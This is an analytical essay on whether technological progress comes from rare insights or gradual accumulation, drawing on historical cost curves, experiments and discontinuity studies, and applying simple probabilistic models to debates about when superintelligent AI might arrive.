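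Simultaneous discovery is good evidence against the idea that progress depends on one irreplaceable genius. It's weaker evidence against discrete insights, because calculus was a discrete insight even though two people had it. When several people reach an idea within a few years, after centuries in which nobody did, the most likely explanation is that something they all needed had only recently become available.

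### Falling costs

Price records are evidence for steady accumulation. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues published *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which used data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. Using only the data up to some past year, they forecast the following years with several formulas and compared the forecasts with what happened.

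Two of the formulas did especially well. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, links cost to experience:

*c* = *a* *x*^(−*w*)

*c* is the cost of one unit, *x* is the number of units ever made, *a* sets the starting level, and *w* determines how quickly costs fall. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. The other formula is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much people produce.

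Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They were hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% every year, so both formulas describe the same curve. This makes it hard to tell from the data whether costs fell because people learned by making things or would have fallen anyway.

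These curves give strong reason to expect that a technology already improving steadily will keep improving. But a cost curve starts only when someone has a product to sell, so the curves leave out the period before that, when a missing idea would matter most. Nobody could have drawn one for steam engines in 1600, for example. Technologies that failed early are also less likely to leave long price records.

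Smooth progress can also depend on insights. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa (2022) points out that progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth while engineers made major changes to the underlying technology. Somebody had to think of each of those changes, even if none shows up as a kink in the curve.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

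Small improvements can add up even when nobody knows why they work. In 2019, Derex and colleagues gave 140 French students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each spoke, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so the wheel had 20,736 configurations.

The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries, and the next student saw the settings and speeds of the last two tries. In the 14 chains that passed on only this information, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel could reach about 154, so the chains achieved about seven-tenths of the possible improvement.

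Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.47, while guessing would give about 3.3. The students' understanding hadn't improved along the chains, even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Two factors affect the wheel's speed: how close the weights are to the axle, and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students whose inherited theory covered one factor mostly explored that factor, and they understood the other less well than students who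 had inherited no theory.

The students, however, did better than guessing from the start and mostly tried sensible settings. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the anthropologist Olivier Morin: "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques."

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues got a different result. In their chains, understanding rose along with performance, according to the summary *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. They argue in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) that people's ability to reason about how objects work matters too. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) describes the dispute and introduces a third version of the experiment. Even if Derex and colleagues are right about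 their wheel, which had only four moving parts and gave a score in under half a minute, trial and error is much harder with a machine that takes a year to build.

### Hadza bows

A bow has more features to get right than the wheel, and people have relied on bows for food. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the bows of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start copying their elders' bow-making as young as three.

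The researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the bow. The bow-makers understood only some of these trade-offs. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than any attempt to improve performance.

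So people can make a very good bow, and teach others to make one, without fully understanding it. But the men did understand some important parts of the design, and Harris doesn't think researchers have to choose between culture and reasoning. Boyd, who helped run both this study and the 2019 wheel experiment, leans more towards culture. The interviews may understate what the men know, because a skilled maker can feel that a bow is wrong without being able to answer a question about it.

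Understanding probably matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it to new materials or tasks. Triewald's failed engine in Sweden, with its unusually large cylinder, may be an example.

Trial and error also has trouble reaching a design if every halfway version works worse than the one people already have. A bow-maker can try a slightly longer bow, but half a separate condenser is useless. An insight would matter most for designs like the condenser.

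### Searching for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for discontinuities, or sudden jumps, in measured trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers deliberately chose inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. Discover Magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for a strong example.

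They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose the last record was set five years ago at 600 units, and the trend had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units is a gain of 200, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the new record clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

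They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. Averaged over all the trends, such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress.

The biggest jump came from nuclear weapons. Katja Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. If explosives had kept quadrupling in power every thousand years, that increase would have taken more than five thousand years. AI Impacts' own estimate is about seven thousand.

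Whether a jump appears depends on the measure, even for nuclear weapons. Grace found no clear evidence that the first ones delivered explosive power more cheaply than ordinary explosives. If the study had tracked explosive power per dollar, its most dramatic jump might not have appeared.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. Until 1919 the fastest way across was by ship, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were also improving, but they couldn't fly far enough to compete. The first one to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and 351 years ahead of the trend in how quickly anyone could carry a military load across the ocean. Airspeed itself had improved fairly smoothly, and the records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. The jump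 in crossing speed came when the planes' range passed the width of the Atlantic.

Some jumps had little to do with new ideas. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship would be worthwhile. It ran at a loss for years. AI Impacts put it 400 years ahead of the trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead assuming ship sizes were already accelerating. The tallest Egyptian pyramid was also a large jump, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

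Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor found in 1987 came directly from surprising new science. A new theory of bridge design also helped make the George Washington Bridge possible. The rest owed more to money, ambition or a threshold like the width of the ocean. Penicillin was an important discovery, but it caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. Counting jumps is therefore a poor way to count insights, and Grace lists how jumps and insights are connected as an open question.

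### A less selective list

AI Impacts' results don't show how common jumps are in general, because its researchers went looking for them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read up on each. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the possible jumps as big, or 24% of the list.

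Sempere's measurements are worse, though his sample is better. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. He counts aluminium among the big jumps because, he says, new processes made it much cheaper in the 1880s. But AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* found that the available price figures for aluminium seriously conflict.

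Sempere guessed that a stricter study would confirm about a third of his 12 big jumps, or 8% of the 50 technologies on his list. AI Impacts replied that it had already investigated seven of the 12 and found a large, robust jump in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five would be confirmed, or 10% of the list. This is a rough check based on only seven cases, but the two estimates are close, and both are well below the 32% of trends in AI Impacts' own study.

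The 10% figure is the chance over a technology's whole history, so the chance in any particular decade is much lower. Leaving out printing, Sempere found that the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, with a range of 13 to 163 years. From this he estimated a chance of roughly 1% a year for technologies that ever have a jump, or 0.1% a year for a technology about which we know nothing else. For AI he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a jump and 2% a year if it does, but he describes this as judgement rather than calculation.

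### Is gradual progress only hindsight?

Sempere's survey led to an argument about gradualism, the view that even very important changes usually continue earlier trends. One commenter thought the distinction between gradual and sudden change was nearly useless, because anyone who searches the archives long enough can find some measure that rose smoothly. The commenter suggested asking whether a change surprised the people who had to respond to it, as large European ships must have surprised the Aztecs, even if the ships had developed gradually.

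Sempere replied that he hadn't looked for smooth curves. Radar, for example, improved through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because this happened so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

Both have a point, because they are interested in different things. A general facing a new weapon cares how much warning he gets, while somebody forecasting an invention wants to know whether people following the right measurements could have seen it coming. In the case of ballistic missiles, Grace notes that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, so an observer could have predicted a leap in the speed of attack once rockets could cross an ocean.

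Another participant wanted to separate jumps in technology from jumps in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, involved both. A government that suddenly spends a hundred times more on a known method may move decades ahead of the trend without any new idea, and an observer might predict this from budgets.

### Before and after a breakthrough

Korzekwa looked at what happens around major advances such as the laser, the telegraph and penicillin, and describes four patterns:

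1. The first version is nearly always bad. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks.
2. Progress then speeds up. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960.
3. Less famous advances come shortly before the famous one. Before penicillin, doctors already had a drug for bacterial infections so much better than earlier ones that people called it a "magic bullet".
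4. Experts disagree until the end about what will work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

If these patterns hold, an insight usually comes in the middle of a run of smaller advances and starts another one. AI Impacts' trends also suggest this. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of them, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

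The evidence for the patterns is fairly weak, and Korzekwa estimates a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Most of his cases began as suggestions for AI Impacts' search, so they are famous inventions with convenient measurements. Technology in general was also accelerating from about 1700 to 1950, so almost any advance in that period would have closely followed rapid progress.

The steam engine fits only some of these patterns. Savery's pump was a poor first version of the kind Korzekwa describes, but Newcomen's engine was useful in coal mines straight away. Nuclear weapons are another exception, since the first ones already worked as weapons. The fourth pattern may matter most to a forecaster, because it implies that experts normally disagree shortly before a breakthrough. But experts also disagree about ideas that never work, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how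 long the wait will be.

### New combinations of old parts

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur offers an explanation for why insights and accumulation so often appear together. He argues that people make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can then become a part of others. An insight, on this account, is usually the thought that certain parts would work together, and people can act on it only once those parts exist. Newcomen's engine combined a brewer's boiler, a piston like Papin's, the condensing steam that Savery had used and the rods of an ordinary mine pump, none of which was new.

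Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a computer simulation in 2006. The program started with one simple logic circuit and a list of useful tasks. It wired parts together at random and kept any circuit that did a listed task, or did it better than before, so that later circuits could use it as a part. After a few hundred thousand steps, the program had produced circuits that could add eight-digit binary numbers. A random search would never have found a working circuit of that size directly, because there are too many possible ones. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate tasks, the complicated circuits stopped appearing.

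In this simulation, nearly all the progress came from accumulation, though an observer who watched only for the eight-digit adder would have seen nothing for a long time and then a sudden success. The simulation also suggests that people might get stuck before reaching a complicated device if the simpler devices on the way to it aren't useful, because nobody will build or keep them.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman worked out the mathematics of combining ideas. With *n* ideas, people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. A new idea can pair with each of the *n* old ones, so if a fraction *p* of the pairs are useful, it leads on average to *pn* more ideas.

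Suppose one in 100 pairs of ideas can be combined into a useful new idea. In a society with 50 ideas, each new idea leads to only half of another on average, so a burst of invention soon dies out. With 200 ideas, each new one leads to two more, those lead to at least four, and the stock grows explosively. This can happen without anyone becoming cleverer or any single idea being especially important. We would expect such a process to produce a long period of very slow change followed by rapid growth, as in the history from stone tools to the steam engine.

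The explosion can't continue at that rate, because somebody has to test the pairs, and a million ideas would give about 500 billion of them. Weitzman concluded that growth eventually depends on how much time and money people can spend turning possible ideas into working ones, not on how many ideas there are to try. The model also treats all pairs as equally promising, but much of an inventor's skill lies in knowing which combinations aren't worth trying.

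Some of the parts that inventors combine have to come from outside existing technology. Arthur says that technologies use natural phenomena, and people have to discover a phenomenon before they can use it. Before anyone understood air pressure, miners could have rearranged their pumps and pipes for a long time without thinking of Newcomen's engine.

### The same progress at two scales

Much of the disagreement between the two pictures comes from measuring different things. Suppose a machine has 50 parts that cost the same amount, and someone has an idea that halves the cost of one of them. This is a major change for the people who make that part, but it makes the whole machine only 1% cheaper. If such ideas arrive often enough for different parts, the price of the machine falls smoothly, as prices did in the data from Nagy and colleagues. The reverse happened with transatlantic flight, where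 many small improvements to aeroplanes added up to one large drop in the time it took to cross an ocean.

So we can't tell whether progress needed insights from whether a trend is smooth or jumps. People who argue over whether technology advanced by insights or by accumulation are often describing the same events at different scales.

They still disagree about whether people can get from existing technology to the technology they want by steps that are each worth taking. The trend so far can't settle this, because a necessary part may depend on a phenomenon nobody has discovered.

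Nuclear weapons depended on both insight and accumulation. Improving TNT would never have released the energy in an atomic nucleus. That required nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which two chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. Within a few months, teams in Paris and New York independently found that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Building a bomb then took six years and an enormous number of smaller advances. From early 1939, people who followed nuclear physics had some warning that such a weapon might be possible, but before then they could not have predicted its date from any trend in explosives or physics.

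## What each picture implies for the date of superintelligence

If ASI needs a handful of new insights, its date depends heavily on luck, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. If it needs hundreds of small improvements, some will take longer than expected and others less time, but these differences will mostly cancel out, so the date is easier to predict.

### Counting the missing steps

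Suppose ASI needs *n* more steps, and researchers find them one after another, at random times, at an average rate of *r* a year. The wait then has a mean of *n*/*r* years and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of √*n*/*r* years. The chance of finding all the steps within *t* years is

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*rt*) [1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)^(*n*−1)/(*n* − 1)!]

where everything after the minus sign is the chance of finding fewer than *n* steps in that time.

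| | Steps needed | Steps a year | Mean wait | Standard deviation | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few insights | 5 | 0.5 | 10 years | 4.5 years | 11% |
| Many small improvements | 500 | 50 | 10 years | 0.45 years | practically zero |

Both waits average ten years. With five insights, there is a 13% chance of waiting more than fifteen years, while with 500 improvements the wait will very probably be between nine and eleven. So the belief that ASI needs insights is a reason to give a wider range of dates, but not by itself a reason to expect ASI later.

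Nobody knows *n*, the number of insights needed. Suppose insights still come once every two years, but *n* is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 25.

| Insights needed | Mean wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 92% | practically zero |
| 5 | 10 years | 11% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 50 years | practically zero | 99% |
| Equally likely to be any of these | 21 years | 34% | 33% |

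The median wait is about nine years whether we know that *n* is 5 or think it could be any of the three. But our uncertainty about *n* triples the chance of success within five years and raises the chance of a wait longer than thirty years from almost nothing to one in three. Not knowing *n* matters far more here than not knowing when each insight will come. This uncertainty is also harder to reduce, because we can estimate *r* from how often such insights came in the past, but we can't use that record to estimate how many are left.

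We learn a little by waiting. In the last row of the table, the chance of success is 13% in the first year. If five years pass without success, it drops to about 5% in the sixth, because the case with 25 missing insights now looks more likely. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also lowered the chance with each year of failure, but its assumption corresponds to a single step with an unknown rate in this model.

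The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every step is necessary, although researchers may find a way around one, and that no time is needed for engineering after the last step. It also assumes a constant rate, which could rise as the field grows or fall as people use up the easier ideas. The tiny standard deviation for 500 improvements reflects only chance in when they arrive, not uncertainty about how many are needed. If the true number were 1,000, the mean wait would be twenty years instead of ten.

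The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that steps come one after another. If five teams could each work on a different insight at the same time, with the same average wait of two years for each, the mean total wait would fall from 10 years to 4.6, and the chance of finishing within five years would rise from 11% to 65%. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi argues that working in parallel like this is mostly not possible, because many insights about intelligence depend on earlier ones, and extra researchers can barely speed up such a sequence.

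### Nineteen insights out of twenty

The model gives a date for the last step but does not specify what AI can do before then. Suppose ASI needs twenty insights, which arrive every two years on average, so the mean wait is forty years. After the nineteenth, the mean remaining wait is only two years. If each insight supplied a twentieth of the final capability, everyone could see that ASI was close. But if the first nineteen supplied almost nothing, someone judging by what AI could do in year 38 might reasonably think ASI was still decades away.

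Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about which of these is more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had predicted in an essay that AI would transform the economy gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky objected that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the intelligence of a system with all of them. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of a human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no currency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

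Nuclear reactors show how a threshold can arise from a smooth change. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows if the ratio of each generation to the one before is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a ratio of 0.999 falls to about 0.005% of its starting level, while one with a ratio of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when it becomes good enough at improving itself, or when researchers find a method that generalises as widely as human thought.

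Christiano replied that earlier systems will have done nearly the same thing as the decisive system, but less well. If one system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, a system built several years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He agreed that a single project often goes from useless to working when somebody adds a missing piece, but he didn't expect this at the leading laboratories, because they have already taken the easy gains. He thought DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected AI to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact after it reached human level.

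This answer depends on many well-funded groups working on the approach that eventually succeeds, which Yudkowsky doubts will happen. When the Wright brothers flew, the world was spending a great deal on transport but very little on aeroplanes. Christiano accepted that his argument would weaken if investment rose so fast that competitors had no time to catch up, for example from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

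The two men tried to find a bet that would test their views and mostly failed. Christiano predicted that Codex, an early OpenAI coding assistant, would start with less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double it annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt forward in two. A view that allows almost any path beforehand is hard to refute and hard to use, as Christiano complained. Still, Yudkowsky needs only to show that a threshold is possible, and the human brain shows that it is. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps are fairly rare in the history of technology, which favours Christiano, though its sample includes very few inventions that could help to improve themselves.

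### Steel, bridges and horses

The 2025 debate between Tsvi and Demski is largely about *n* and *r*, although neither puts it that way. Tsvi starts from the idea that a computer doesn't contain general intelligence until somebody works out what to put in it, just as piles of steel don't turn into bridges by chance. He sees no good evidence that people have worked out most of it.

Demski replied that bridges become much more likely when people are trying to build them, and that the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off too. Tsvi granted the first point but said that anyone predicting a bridge within a few years should have seen a small version that proved the main parts could work. Demski thinks today's language models come close to such a proof, and Tsvi disagrees.

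Demski's best evidence is that laboratories have changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. Early language models learned to imitate human writing, so they could be only about as good as that writing. In late 2022, ChatGPT added training on people's judgements of its answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it. In September 2024, the first "reasoning models" added training on problems with answers that a computer can check. The limit then became whatever we can test, which may be far above human ability. Demski sees no reason for the changes to stop there.

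Tsvi compares this to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other ways to propel them. He likewise expects AI to keep improving but doubts that current ideas will take it to ASI. Demski broadly accepts the story about vehicles but thinks the choice of method matters less in AI. In his view, quite different methods have performed about equally well given similar ingenuity and computing power.

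They also disagree about why AI has improved so quickly. Demski compares its progress to water rising behind a dam, from under an inch to several feet. Tsvi answers that another dam upstream has just opened fully, meaning that AI developers have used up a huge stock of human writing. They can do this only once, so the recent rise is a poor guide to the next one. Demski thinks the water released upstream will burst a second dam, because a model that has absorbed everything people have written about AI could help researchers combine all their ideas in one system, even if it produced no new ideas.

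Both men look for signs of originality in current models, but they mostly disagree about what counts. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which a language model saw only the inputs and outputs of a computer function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Tsvi thinks the model merely attached a label to a concept it already had, whereas children form most of their concepts for themselves. Demski also mentions the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using about as much text as a person encounters. Tsvi takes this to mean only that they did much worse than current models. Demski replies that the entrants had small budgets and that a larger effort might do far better.

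I find it hard to score these exchanges because each side can explain every result in terms of its own view. But Tsvi listed some things he expected language models not to do within the next few years, including insightful science on their own, and these predictions are easier to check.

### How rare is an insight?

Tsvi thinks the missing ideas are of a kind that most people never have. A lucky person has one in a lifetime, and a historic genius has several. In his view, they take long struggle and deep knowledge of a problem, so researchers with ten times as much free time wouldn't have ten times as many. He also thinks the big laboratories are mostly working on something else, and that doing the wrong work three times faster won't help. He put the chance that their current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and in the comments below the debate he put his own probability at around 1%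 or 0.5%.

Demski asked which other fields this picture of progress comes from. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster with a few modest improvements, and Demski imagines that a rocket engineer can improve an engine several times in a career without being a genius. He argued that progress tends to be easier when people have done little optimisation so far, when related technologies are improving, and when they can quickly test whether an idea works. He thinks all of this helps AI research, although he agrees that better hardware alone won't lead to ASI within a decade.

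In *Views*, Tsvi gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within the next ten to fifteen years or so, with a median around 2075, but stressed that these numbers were little better than guesses. In the model, two missing ideas that each take thirty years on average would give a median wait of about fifty years, a 7% chance of AGI within twelve or thirteen years, and a 1% chance within four and a half, which is close to his figures. With ten missing ideas and the same median, the chance of AGI within twelve or thirteen years would be only about 0.02%.

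So Tsvi's forecast could come from very few missing ideas that are very hard to find, or from uncertainty about how many are missing, and doesn't require a long list of them. He prefers the second explanation, and suggests mixing several distributions of this kind and then adjusting them for the number of people doing original research.

Demski instead counts major changes in training method. He notes that these have come about once every two years, fifteen times as often as the events in the example that fits Tsvi's forecast. Their values of *n* are therefore hard to compare. Someone who counts changes of training method may need a larger *n* than someone who counts only once-a-generation ideas, but may still expect a much shorter wait. Forecasters need to agree on the size of a step before they argue about how many remain.

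### Demski's move to 30%

At different points in the debate, Demski gave a 60%, 50% and 30% chance of ASI by about 2030. He came down to 30% near the end, after reading Tsvi's earlier post and another sceptical essay and trying to work through the next few years step by step.

He began with modest improvements that he thought even Tsvi would accept: models that handle more detail, use tools better and work with more information at once. He then asked whether these would be enough to make AI research accelerate rapidly. At one change of training method every two years, people could expect only one or two more changes before AI helped significantly with research. Either those changes would have to produce AI assistants capable of major innovation, or larger training runs alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure that either was plausible.

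The model implies that he kept his estimate of how fast the changes come but became less confident that one or two more would be enough. At his rate of one change every two years, there was about a 90% chance of at least one more between mid-2025 and the start of 2030, and a 66% chance of at least two. If he had been confident that two would be enough, his estimate should have stayed above 60%. His figure of 30% is consistent with needing three or four.

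Demski also expects the yearly chance of ASI to drop sharply after about 2030. Developers have been multiplying the computing power behind their largest models by roughly 3.55 each year, according to an analysis by Vladimir Nesov that he cites, and they can't afford to keep up that pace for much longer. Tsvi asked why the drop should be sharp, since researchers might need a little more tinkering, a moderate amount, or a lot. In the model, uncertainty about *n* makes the yearly chance fall, but only gradually. A sharp drop requires *r* to fall, and Demski's argument about money is a reason to expect that. But he gives no more than a 10% chance of ASI by 2030 from larger training runs alone, so for him the spending matters mainly because it also supports new methods.

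Mateusz Bagiński, who had taken part in an earlier live discussion, objected to his remaining 30%. He compared AI research to a game of whack-a-mole, in which new problems keep popping up. He agreed that researchers who can keep trying might eventually succeed, but he worried that the problems may all come from one underlying fault, and that fixing them individually is unlikely to remove it by 2030.

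Demski thinks researchers could find the underlying fault by studying the individual failures, and that the AI they use will get stronger with each repair. This seems reasonable, and Newcomen found the air trapped in his engine in much this way. But the argument gives more support to the claim that researchers will succeed than to any particular date, which was Bagiński's point.

### A sudden arrival

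Steven Byrnes also thinks an essential idea is missing, but expects extremely fast progress once somebody has it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and will never acquire through more training. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and its design has to fit in a small genome. Evolution had little time to change that design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design have invented farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors didn't need on the savannah.

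Byrnes thinks that laboratories using language models are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and labour. An AI with the core would learn robotics or industrial design as people do, without separate research for each. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train it to human level. He estimates that the last stretch of research before ASI would take between zero and thirty person-years. Thirty person-years of work would take ten people three years, or a hundred people under four months if they divided it perfectly. The millions of person-years that he attributes to *AI 2027* would take a hundred people at least ten thousand years.

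The takeoff in this scenario is sudden even if the AI never improves itself. If Byrnes is right, it would also start from a kind of research that looks unimportant until shortly before superintelligence arrives. His view is therefore an extreme case of the threshold argument.

Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful idea if it existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they become possible, but offers wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, yet the proof may turn out to be short and elegant.

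The suitcase is a weak example, because far less money depended on it than depends on AI. The chain reaction doesn't support his argument much either, since physicists worked out how to produce one within months of discovering fission. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better comparison, because many capable people have long wanted a proof and lack of effort is not the obvious reason they don't have one.

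Even if there is a simple core, the last stretch may take longer than Byrnes thinks. The brain shows that a compact design for general intelligence exists, but not that an early, faulty version would need little more work. Watt needed eleven years to turn his condenser into a full-scale engine, and getting from the discovery of fission to a bomb took six. Software researchers can test a new algorithm the same day, without casting a cylinder or building a factory. That makes a short last stretch plausible, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as thirty person-years.

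The three positions look like this:

| | What is missing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tsvi | several rare, deep ideas | around 1% or less by 2030; median around 2075 |
| Demski | many repairs and perhaps a few changes of training method | about 30% by 2030 |
| Byrnes | one new kind of AI | probably 5 to 25 years |

In their debate, Tsvi says AGI and Demski says ASI, but both treat the two as roughly the same event. Byrnes offers his range without much confidence. If one step is missing and the mean wait for it is fifteen years, it has about a 53% chance of arriving within that range and a 28% chance of arriving sooner. Someone who accepts that one big insight is missing can therefore hold Byrnes's view and expect ASI decades before Tsvi does.

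The two views also differ on what evidence to watch for. On Demski's view, better language models are a sign that ASI is getting closer, and a long period without improvement would be a reason to expect it later. On Byrnes's view, neither is much evidence about the date, and the useful evidence would come from small experiments with unfamiliar designs. Most of these will fail, and the one that leads to ASI might not look impressive until ASI is only months or a few years away.

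## Where progress in AI has come from

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold every year. That growth could have improved AI a good deal without any new ideas, but AI has improved faster than more computing power alone would explain. Researchers call the rest algorithmic progress, in which better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Like the steam engine's gains, this progress could have come from many small improvements or mainly from one or two insights like Watt's condenser.

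### Measuring a better method

Researchers count the computation used to train a model in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If a new method reaches an old model's score with a third of the operations, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies this gain by the number of operations used to get "effective compute". A laboratory that triples both the gain and the number of operations has nine times as much effective compute as before.

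Early estimates compared models at a single score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Such estimates depend on the score chosen. Better methods appear to matter little at an easy score, which an old model can reach with more computation, and to account for nearly all the progress at a hard score, which an old model may never reach.

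Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started instead from a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, they replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of the model, so a later model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. They fitted this formula to hundreds of language models and estimated that the computation needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

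*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two estimates close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices for AI models implied about threefold. These support the estimate only mildly, because the first is a guess and the second concerns the cost of running models.

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that true growth might therefore be as much as nine times slower than the formula's estimate. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

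A further difficulty is that computation and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell which deserves the credit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by looking at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, the developers had used the same methods and data but different amounts of computation. On a scale that combines many tests, a model's capability *C* then depends on its training computation *F*:

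*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across the three families, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

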